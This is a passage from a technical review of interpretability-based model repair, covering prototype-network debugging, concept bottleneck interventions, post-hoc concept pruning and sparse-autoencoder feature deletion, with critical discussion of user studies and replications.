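| Correct answers in Sixt and colleagues | Relevant? | Image grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Extracted concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
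| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the plain grid (p = 0.44). They made the colour shortcut much easier to find but caused more false alarms about the background. The altered pictures changed slightly in background colour, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. Participants who saw the extracted concepts did worse than guessing. Many people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, and a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or posture mattered.

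All three groups studied the same network and the same number of pictures, so the differences in their results come from the displays. The comparison is much cleaner than the one in *HIVE*, but it included no prototype networks and so can't rank them. Sixt and colleagues also designed the animals to be hard for methods that work on separate patches, since no single patch shows where the legs are relative to the spine. Still, a sorted grid of pictures takes almost no effort to make, works for any classifier and revealed much of what this one relied on, so a study claiming that prototypes help people find shortcuts should include a group that uses such a grid.

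### Teaching a network to forget a prototype

The design has a clearer advantage once somebody has found a fault. Setting a prototype's weights to zero removes its contribution exactly, just as setting the asthma term to zero does for asthma. A saliency map provides no similar way to remove a contribution. But unlike asthma, which was a single named column, a shortcut may activate several prototypes, and further training can create more of them.

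Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, address this with a method called ProtoPDebug. A user looks at each prototype alongside the training pictures that activate it most. If it responds to something irrelevant, the user marks it, and the program cuts out the offending region and adds it to a list of things to forget. The user can also add good prototypes to a list of things to remember. The network then trains further with two extra penalties:

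forget = (1/v) Σ_y max a(p, f), remember = −(1/v) Σ_y min a(p, r).

Here v is the number of classes, and a(p, f) is the similarity between a prototype p of class y and a forbidden cut-out f for that class. The first penalty grows when any prototype of the class resembles a forbidden cut-out. In the second penalty, r is a cut-out worth keeping, and the penalty falls as the least similar pair of prototype and r becomes more alike. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks wrong. Because the forbidden cut-outs stay on the list, the network can't easily learn the same shortcut again.

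The main test used five bird species. The researchers added a coloured square to every training picture of three of them, with a different colour for each species, and left the test pictures unmarked. An uncorrected ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test pictures than one trained on clean pictures. ProtoPDebug received three corrections, one cut-out per square, and matched the clean network.

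The main comparison was with IAIA-BL, an earlier method for prototype networks that requires a person to mark the irrelevant pixels in individual pictures. With three marked pictures, IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected network. It improved with more marking but still fell short of the clean network when every training picture was marked. A correction to a prototype applies wherever the square appears, while a pixel mask covers only one picture. The researchers chose the strength of IAIA-BL's penalty by its score on the test pictures, so that choice did not put IAIA-BL at a disadvantage.

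This is good evidence that "forget" feedback removes a known shortcut with little effort. We learn little from it about finding shortcuts, because the experimenters knew where the squares were and supplied the corrections. In the bird tests, they also switched off the "remember" penalty and skipped the training step that replaces each prototype with a real patch, because that step tended to draw prototypes towards the squares. The repaired networks therefore lacked one of the features that make ProtoPNet interpretable.

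Two harder tests used the full procedure. For five species whose backgrounds had misled the network, the average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Fixing one shortcut sometimes exposed another. After the network stopped relying on the branches behind one species, it began relying on a chain in the pictures, which the user also had to reject. On chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, where the test images came from different collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement that still left a poor classifier. A later version of the paper adds an online experiment with feedback from laypeople and reports that their corrections were effective.

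### Choosing among equally good networks

Retraining after each round of feedback is slow, and a penalty only discourages the unwanted prototype. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by finding many good networks in advance. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is close to the best achievable, where loss is the measure of error that training minimises. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and varies only the last-layer weights w. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

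L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is a matrix describing how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid centred on w*. To remove prototype j, the program looks for the part of the ellipsoid where wⱼ = 0. Any point there is a network that ignores the prototype and still meets the limit. If the ellipsoid contains no such point, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed without too much loss. These calculations take seconds.

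An invented example with two prototypes shows why this is better than simply deleting a weight. Suppose the best weights are 2 and 1, and the prototypes tend to respond to the same pictures, so H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second unchanged raises the loss by ½ · 2² = 2. Also raising the second weight to 2.6 reduces that increase to 0.72. If the limit on the increase is 1, the first prototype can be removed only if the second weight is also raised.

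If both prototypes respond to an orange square and the user rejects only one, the same adjustment will make the network rely more heavily on the other. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of a rather different one. Users therefore need to find *every* prototype that responds to the shortcut.

Their user study tested this on all 200 bird species, with coloured squares added to the training pictures of 100 of them. The researchers looked through many trained networks and chose one that had clearly overfitted to the squares. They judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly confounded, meaning that the highlighted region and the three most similar training patches all lay entirely on squares. They then asked online participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square, using an interface that updated the network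 as the participants worked.

Fifty-one people finished, but the researchers rejected 20 for finding two or fewer of the 27, or for removing more than two prototypes that came from pictures without squares. On average, the other 31 removed 80.8 prototypes, three times the researchers' count, and took 33.6 minutes. Some of the extra removals may have been reasonable, since the researchers' standard was strict and many other prototypes partly covered a square. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting all the errors within half an hour. Coloured squares are also unusually easy to recognise. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which presents an interactive method for a later kind of prototype network, notes that users often come across prototypes with no clear meaning.

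To compare methods, the researchers gave each one the same participants' lists of prototypes to remove.

| Method in Donnelly and colleagues | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points, mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set them to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

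Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug had higher average accuracy, but its results varied so much that some of the repaired networks were far worse than the original. It also removed less of what users had rejected. Given feedback from one participant who had found all 27, ProtoPDebug produced a network that still had 21 prototypes that mostly covered a square. Proto-RSet's network had 7, none of which the participant had flagged.

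Retraining the last layer took eight minutes and was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet. However, it only penalises the weights of rejected prototypes, and in a separate test some of those weights increased again. A stricter version deletes the prototypes and refits the remaining weights. When the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks trained on three datasets, this version kept its accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet but took longer. They left it out of the user study, although it would have been the strongest competitor. Proto-RSet's clearest advantage is therefore speed, which matters a lot to someone who wants to try a change and see the result.

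None of the methods reliably made the network better at recognising birds. The validation pictures had no squares, so a prototype that responds only to squares did little harm there, and removing it could not improve accuracy much. The accuracy figures show that the repairs did little damage elsewhere, but they don't measure whether the repairs worked. A more direct test would put the orange square on pictures of the wrong species and count how often the network is fooled before and after the repair.

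Proto-RSet's guarantee has a similar limitation. It concerns loss on the *training* pictures, so the method may not allow the removal of a shortcut that is very useful there. Donnelly and colleagues set a looser limit in the user study for this reason. The problem may also have come up in their second case, a network that classifies skin lesions. They wanted to remove ten of its 21 prototypes, which duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet reported that removing the tenth was impossible, and when the researchers forced it, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present this as a useful warning, which it may be. But if the tenth prototype was a shortcut that also worked on the test pictures, the fall shows how much the network depended on it, and the hospital would still want it removed. As with the asthma term, accuracy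 on data that contain the shortcut isn't enough to decide whether to remove it.

### No dense network among the repairs

Both repair studies tested only ways of correcting prototype networks. Neither included a dense network corrected with post hoc tools. The results therefore help someone fix a prototype network they already have, but they don't show that prototype networks are easier to repair than dense ones.

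One suitable method for a dense network is "right for the right reasons", described by Bontempelli and colleagues. A person marks the irrelevant pixels in a picture, and training then penalises the network for large gradients at those pixels. IAIA-BL applies the same approach to prototypes, and its failure with only three marked pictures suggests that a dense network would also need many marked pictures. But none of these studies tried the method on a dense network.

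A simpler repair is for a developer who notices the squares to paint them out of the training pictures and retrain, which gives the clean network in the ProtoPDebug experiment. This works equally well for a dense network and requires no access to its internals. ProtoPDebug matched the clean network but did not beat it, so its advantage would have to come from saving labour or helping people notice the shortcut. It probably saves little labour for squares, which a short program can erase, and more for branches and sky. No one has yet tested whether prototypes help people notice a shortcut sooner than saliency maps or a sorted grid of pictures do. Matching the networks for such a test would be easy, since Chen and colleagues trained six pairs that differed in accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

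## Concept bottleneck models: correcting single predictions

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose and name a set of properties, called concepts, which the network must predict before it predicts anything else. A user who sees that the predicted value of a concept is wrong can enter the right one and get a new answer. The prototypes in a ProtoPNet have no names, so someone shown a patch of feathers has to guess whether the network uses its colour, its pattern or something else.

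### From picture to concepts to label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave an old idea its current name and were the first to study systematically what happens when the concepts are corrected. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One function, g, maps an input x to concept values ĉ = g(x), and another, f, maps those values to a prediction ŷ = f(ĉ). Since f does not receive x, the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts.

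Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. It uses two losses, L_C for errors in the concepts and L_Y for errors in the answer. *Independent* training trains g to minimise L_C and f to minimise L_Y from the true concepts. *Sequential* training trains g the same way but trains f on g's predicted concepts, including the wrong ones. *Joint* training trains both together to minimise L_Y + λL_C. If λ is small, the concepts can come to represent whatever helps predict the answer instead of what their names describe, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

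Here is an invented example with two concepts. A model distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, and f computes the log-odds of Savannah as

−0.5 + 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm-coloured eyebrow).

In one photograph, a Savannah sparrow's chest is in shadow. The first part of the model gives 0.1 for stripes and 0.3 for the eyebrow, so the log-odds of Savannah are −0.8, a probability of 31%, and the model predicts Le Conte's. A birdwatcher who can make out the stripes changes the 0.1 to 1. This raises the log-odds to 1.9, a probability of 87%, and the prediction changes to Savannah.

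In this example f is an additive model, as readable as the arrest score. But g is still a dense network, so the birdwatcher can't see why it missed the stripes.

### Accuracy before and after corrections

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3 and ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other had 11,788 photographs of the 200 bird species used to test ProtoPNet, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network without concepts and a "multitask" network that predicted both the concepts and the answer but did not use the predicted concepts to reach the answer.

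| Model in Koh and colleagues | Arthritis grade (root mean square error) | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% | not reported |

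Before any corrections, the bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays and between 2.4 and 6.8 points on the birds.

The researchers then simulated an expert with a program that looked up the true concept values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all those about wing colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. Independent models gained the most, probably because their second part had learned from true concepts. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error on the X-rays, because its concepts matched their names poorly.

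To test the models on changed backgrounds, Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene in the training pictures, then shuffled the scenes in the test pictures. The bottleneck models got almost half the birds wrong, but they made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. A plausible reason they did better is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and the background is a poor clue to it.

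This is an advantage against a shortcut, and nobody had to find it first. But the bottleneck models were also trained on 112 concept labels per picture, which the ordinary network didn't have. The multitask network was trained on those labels too, so testing it would have shown whether the advantage came from the labels or from the bottleneck.

### Can people intervene on a dense network?

Koh and colleagues argued that post hoc analysis is no substitute for a bottleneck. They trained linear probes to find the concepts in the ordinary network's activations. The probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. On the X-rays, the probes' error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

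Their second argument applies even to a perfectly accurate probe. If the probe detects stripes from a weighted combination of activations, it's unclear how to change those activations to alter only the network's representation of the stripes. Without such a change, it's hard to test whether the network uses the stripes at all. The multitask network has the same problem, because a user can overwrite its concept predictions but its answer doesn't depend on them.

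Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, replied with a way to make the change. It has three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at some middle layer, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. When a person supplies concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λL_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe agree with the person, and the second keeps z′ close to the original z. Here λ sets the balance between the two.
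3. Pass z′ through the remaining layers to get a new prediction.

With a linear probe and a single concept, step 2 moves the activations along the direction the probe uses to detect that concept. For the shaded sparrow, the birdwatcher would mark the stripes as present and leave the eyebrow at the probe's original estimate, and the search would look for a small change in the activations that fits both. This answers the objection about changing one concept alone only for the concepts the probe measures, since the same change might also alter something else.

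Laguna and colleagues also defined *intervenability*, the average amount by which corrections reduce the loss on the final answer:

E[ L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y) ],

where ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ′ is the prediction after the correction, and the average runs over inputs and over choices of which concepts to correct. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the sparrow's falls from 1.17 to 0.14, a gain of 1.03. A negative average means that corrections do harm. High intervenability isn't always a virtue, because a model that already has every concept right gains nothing from being told. It needs to be read together with accuracy.

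A network can also be trained for intervenability. Laguna and colleagues froze the layers up to z, supplied the true values of a random half of the concepts for each example, and adjusted the later layers until the edited activations led to the right answers. They tested this on seven datasets, one in two versions.

| Data in Laguna and colleagues | Do corrections help the untuned network? | Network fine-tuned for intervenability |
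|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all concepts known | Yes, but much less than they help the bottleneck | About level with the bottleneck |
| Synthetic, 30 of 120 concepts known | Yes, and it beats the bottleneck | Gains more from corrections and also beats the bottleneck |
| Animal photographs (AwA2) | Yes | Beats the bottleneck |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | Yes | Gains much more from corrections, but is less accurate before them |
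| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Yes | Gains more from corrections; no bottleneck trained |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert) | No | Gains from corrections and beats the bottleneck |

These results show that it is possible to intervene on a concept in a dense network. They also show that a strict bottleneck is at a disadvantage when its list of concepts leaves out something important, because it discards information that a dense network keeps. On the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, the fine-tuned network had concept labels for only an eighth as many images as the bottleneck but still outperformed it.

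The case for post hoc analysis is weaker than it looks from the table, though. Corrections to an *untuned* network failed on both sets of X-rays, the most realistic tasks. The network that succeeded had extra training with concept labels, so it was no longer simply an ordinary network analyzed after training. The method is also sensitive to how d is measured. When the researchers used the angle between activations instead of the ordinary distance, corrections slightly reduced the untuned network's performance on the animals. In a bottleneck model, the user just changes a number, although that doesn't always help either.

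### The corrector already knows the answer

In all these tests, a program that has the true concepts supplies the corrections. Each correction applies to only one input, and nobody has to notice that anything is wrong. The tests therefore don't measure debugging. They measure how well a model uses correct information, which is useful to know for a doctor who reads X-rays with a model's help.

Sometimes the corrections nearly give away the answer. In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. They acknowledged that this made the results optimistic. The chest X-ray task asked whether there was any finding, and the concepts were thirteen labels such as fracture and pneumonia, so anyone who could fill in all thirteen would hardly need the model. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further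 and inserts a concept taken from the list for the correct class. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on classes that the model often confused, but a user who knew which list to use could have entered the class directly.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The model compares the concepts in a picture with the concepts associated with each class name. For each test picture, they slightly raised the values of the concepts labelled as present. As a useful control, they shuffled which concept each label referred to, without changing the number of concepts per picture or how often each label occurred overall.

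| Accuracy in Shi and colleagues | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Labelled concepts raised slightly | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Same increase, labels shuffled | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Labelled concepts raised four times as much | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| All concept values replaced by the labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |

The control rules out the possibility that raising any handful of values would have helped. The small increase fixed 41% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and made 2.7% of the correct ones wrong. On the bird images, it fixed 61% and made 9.9% wrong. Larger changes made many more correct predictions wrong, so a user needs to know how much to change a concept as well as which one to change.

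However, Shi and colleagues got their concept labels from an object detector that looked only for concepts on the list for the picture's *correct class*, so the labels hint at the answer. Another analysis in the same paper suggests that the hint is strong. Ignoring every concept not on the correct class's list, without correcting anything, raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as the intervention did. Shuffling the labels destroys both the hint and the labels' meaning, so it can't show which of them improved accuracy. A better control would raise *all* the concepts on the correct class's list, whether or not they appear in the picture.

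Other recent tests also have limitations. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suppressed concepts that had contributed to mistakes and found that random suppression had almost no effect. But the test used only misclassified pictures, so it couldn't count the correct predictions that the same suppression would have made wrong. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds deliberately wrong concept values, which should make a model worse if it relies on its concepts. This is a good check that the bottleneck works, but it doesn't test whether people can use it.

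### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the original gains came from simulations and tried the task with people. Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other participants played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Only seven of the twelve participants in the skin study, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option, ever corrected anything.

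The groups in the blackjack study had only 13 people each. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people across two studies. Participants in one tried to spot fraudulent emails, and those in the other tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The three groups that had a model all saw the same model's predictions, so comparing them isolates the effect of showing its concepts and letting people change them.

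| Correct answers in Bogani and colleagues | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

The last three rows do not differ significantly in either study. The option to change concepts added at most a point over only seeing them. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049), but people who choose to use a feature may also be more careful.

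Participants in the sparrow study changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. They were clearly not choosing at random, but they left two-thirds of the mistakes unchanged. Neither study had a group that used a dense network with a post hoc tool, so the results help us judge the value of readable concepts but not which approach is better.

People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) simulated such mistakes in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of imaginary robots whose type depended on known body parts. A dense network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the right list of concepts classified 84.5% correctly before any corrections and 92.0% with perfect corrections. When a simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time, the bottleneck model reached 88.6% if the expert checked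 at most one concept per robot and 86.0% if the expert checked every uncertain concept. With this expert, it had almost no advantage over the uncorrected dense network.

A language model that was correct about as often was much less useful, because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most needed correcting. Even perfect corrections left the bottleneck at 85.7% accuracy when its list of concepts lacked some foot shapes that appeared only in the test. When software had labelled the concepts, accurate corrections *reduced* accuracy, in one case from 71.9% to 53.6%. The cause was leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information beyond what its name covers.

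A true correction can do harm even without leakage. Take another Savannah sparrow, which has both a striped chest and a warm-coloured eyebrow. The model underestimates both, at 0.4 and 0.2. The two errors roughly cancel out, so the log-odds are 0.3 and the model correctly predicts Savannah. If the birdwatcher corrects only the eyebrow, the log-odds fall to −1.3 and the prediction becomes wrong. Correcting the stripes as well raises them to 0.5. Partial corrections matter in practice because few users will check a hundred concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define intervention harm as the rise in average loss after a given set of corrections. They found that training a model to do well when *every* concept is corrected does not reliably prevent harm when only some are. Adding a penalty for each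 correction that increases the loss greatly reduced the problem.

### From an intervention to an edit

After the birdwatcher corrects one shaded sparrow, the model will still miss the stripes on the next one. To turn the correction into an edit, someone has to work out what the failures have in common and change the model so that it handles all of them. This might mean collecting photographs of birds in shadow, correcting their concept labels and retraining g. A test would then check whether the model recognises shaded birds in new photographs, with nobody supplying the concepts, and still recognises birds in good light.

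An intervention can help with the first step by showing which part is at fault. If correcting the concepts fixes the answer, the mistake probably came from g. If the answer is still wrong when every concept is right, the fault is in f or in the list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues applied this reasoning to their robots. With all concepts corrected, the model was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, which suggested that the missing foot shapes were the problem.

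Some methods are designed to make corrections last. Verghese and colleagues cite work on models that learn to re-apply earlier interventions. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) replaces concepts for whole classes that a network confuses. It also measures accuracy on the classes it left alone, which is the right check for unintended harm. Developers can also edit f directly, most simply by deleting a concept for all inputs.

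But an edit to f can undo the benefit of later corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented their model from giving a negative weight to whether a robot has knees, a concept it could detect no better than chance. The weight became zero, and accuracy improved. Knees did matter, though, and the model could no longer use the right value when a person supplied it. Correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 before. Checking only the uncorrected model's accuracy would not have revealed this loss.

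Shi and colleagues' model sometimes labelled a barber chair as a barbershop. By comparing the concepts for the two classes, they found that "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop", and they traced this to the language model that produced the training labels. They then gave the concept the same value for both classes, which affects every picture. On 100 pictures, this fixed five predictions and broke two. This is real debugging, because they found a cause and made a lasting change, but the sample is tiny. The test also lacks an obvious control, which is to reword the description of a barber chair in ordinary CLIP and see whether that works just as well.

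## Removing a shortcut by deleting concepts

The obvious reason to delete a concept from a bottleneck model is to remove a shortcut. Two experiments tested deletion on classifiers that relied on an invalid cue. In a 2022 image experiment, people chose which named concepts to delete. In a 2024 text experiment, researchers deleted sparse-autoencoder features from a language model and compared the result with a concept bottleneck on the same model. The 2024 experiment is one of the few direct tests of the two approaches.

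### Adding a concept layer after training

The bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues trained need concept labels for the training pictures. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by adding the concepts to a network that somebody had already trained. They remove the network's final layer and freeze the rest, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding. For a concept such as "dog", they take 50 pictures with a dog and 50 without, and fit a linear probe that separates the two groups. The vector cᵢ at right angles to the probe's boundary points towards "more dog". The concept's value in a new picture is the extent of the embedding in that direction:

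ĉᵢ = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖².

Finally, they train a new linear layer to predict the class from the concept values alone, pushing most of its weights to zero. The concept pictures can come from another dataset. If no pictures are available, CLIP can supply a vector for the concept's name.

This design falls between the two approaches. Its concepts come from post hoc probes, and most of the network is still dense, but the new final layer receives only the concept values, so changing a concept's weight directly changes the class scores. Because this layer replaces the original one, the result is a new classifier, and deleting a concept from it doesn't repair the original network.

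The performance gap depended on whether the concepts suited the task. With eight medical concepts, the new classifier recognised malignant skin lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss (68.0% on CIFAR-100) by adding a second linear layer that takes the embedding directly as input. But a shortcut deleted from the concepts can survive in that second layer.

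### Deleting a known shortcut

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested deletion on a shortcut they knew in advance. They used MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else appears alongside the labeled object. In each of ten scenarios, a network learned five classes, and one class always appeared with the same companion in training but not in the test. For example, beds always appeared with dogs in training and with cats in the test. In that case, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "bed" to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to restore the original total. For comparison, they fine-tuned the classifier on pictures from the test setting.

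| Accuracy in Yuksekgonul and colleagues, ten scenarios | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Shortcut deleted | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Shortcut deleted, other weights scaled up | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the test setting | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion with rescaling used no new pictures and achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from the rescaling. Deletion alone improved the concepts-only classifier in five scenarios and made it worse in three.

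For example, suppose the class "keyboard" has weights of 1 for keys, 0.5 for a desk and 1.5 for a dog. In a picture of a keyboard with no dog, the concept values are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, so the keyboard score is 0.5, and the class "bed" wins with 1.3. Deleting "dog" raises the keyboard score to 1.1, which still loses. Then doubling the two remaining weights raises it to 2.2, which wins. But the doubling also favours "keyboard" in any picture that contains a desk. The published accuracies appear to count only pictures of the shifted class, so they would rise even if the network had just become more likely to predict "keyboard" in general. The experiment needed a control that scaled up the weights without deleting anything.

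### Thirty people choose what to delete

In the user study, thirty volunteers, who were machine-learning practitioners or researchers, edited classifiers in nine MetaShift scenarios without being told what the shortcut was. For each scenario, they saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class, and removed any they thought would hurt accuracy in the real world. They learned how well they had done only at the end. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and spent 34 seconds per scenario.

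The study compared the participants' pruning with three other methods. Random pruning deleted as many concepts as the participants did, from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most, so it used information that the participants didn't have. Fine-tuning again used pictures from the test setting.

| Accuracy on the shifted class in Yuksekgonul and colleagues, nine scenarios | Concepts only | Hybrid |
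|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Pruning by people raised the concepts-only classifier's accuracy by 9.9 points, while random pruning lowered it by 1.6, so which concepts people chose to delete mattered. All 30 people improved average accuracy, and eight improved accuracy in every scenario. Pruning seems to have done little damage to other classes. In the scenario where every training keyboard came with a cat, it raised the hybrid's accuracy from 52.0% to 78.8% on keyboards and from 76.4% to 81.1% over all five classes, which implies that the other four classes lost less than a point on average.

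This is better evidence about debugging than a simulated correction, because people had to pick out the fault themselves. But they had a lot of help, because the instructions named the affected class and suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to it, and "cat" is easy to reject in a list about keyboards. Every classifier had a fault, so the study couldn't measure how people would have edited a sound one.

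The participants also had to judge the concepts by their names alone. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) found that in a related design, which identifies its concepts automatically and names them afterwards, many of the names did not match what the units represented. Someone who prunes such a model by name may delete the wrong concept.

More seriously, the benefit of editing did not replicate. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) largely confirmed that the concept layer preserves accuracy and works without labelled concept data. But with a known shortcut, deleting concepts moved accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%. In the paper's user study, participants' pruning lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% from random pruning.

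Even greedy pruning lowered accuracy in the replication, to 74.7%. Greedy pruning has to delete as many concepts as the participants did, so this suggests that few of the available concepts were worth deleting. The starting accuracy was also 20 points higher than in the original study. The replicated classifiers may have relied less on the shortcut, or the replication may have measured accuracy over all five classes, where the original classifiers also scored roughly 80%. The second explanation wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the original edits also improved five-class accuracy in the keyboard scenario. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication on their code page. Until someone explains the difference, the original ten-point gain is weak support for the claim that people can repair these classifiers by pruning.

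Neither study gave anyone a dense network to repair. Such a test was possible, since the concept vectors describe directions in an ordinary network's embeddings. An engineer could subtract the "dog" direction from every embedding and keep the network's own final layer. The text experiment edits a language model in a very similar way.

### Deleting features from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

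The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model whose own weights stayed frozen. It read the model's activations near the final layer, averaged over all the words in the biography. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders at many points inside Pythia. Each autoencoder splits an activation vector h into

h = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Deleting feature i means setting fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ from h. Any gender information in ε stays.

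SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the features that matter to the classifier. The importance of feature i is the change in the classifier's loss when fᵢ becomes zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the gradient of the loss at ten points between fᵢ and zero. This left 67 features.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". Another responded to "nurse" and "RN".
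3. Delete the features that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers deleted 55 of the 67, including the "husband" feature, and kept the one for nursing words.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the original, one-sided data.

The paper includes a concept-bottleneck baseline, which the researchers adapted from a method for medical images. They chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation", and used Pythia's activations for each keyword as a concept vector. A biography's 20 concept values were its cosine similarities to these vectors, and a linear layer predicted the profession from these values. The researchers trained this layer on the same one-sided data.

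| Results in Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
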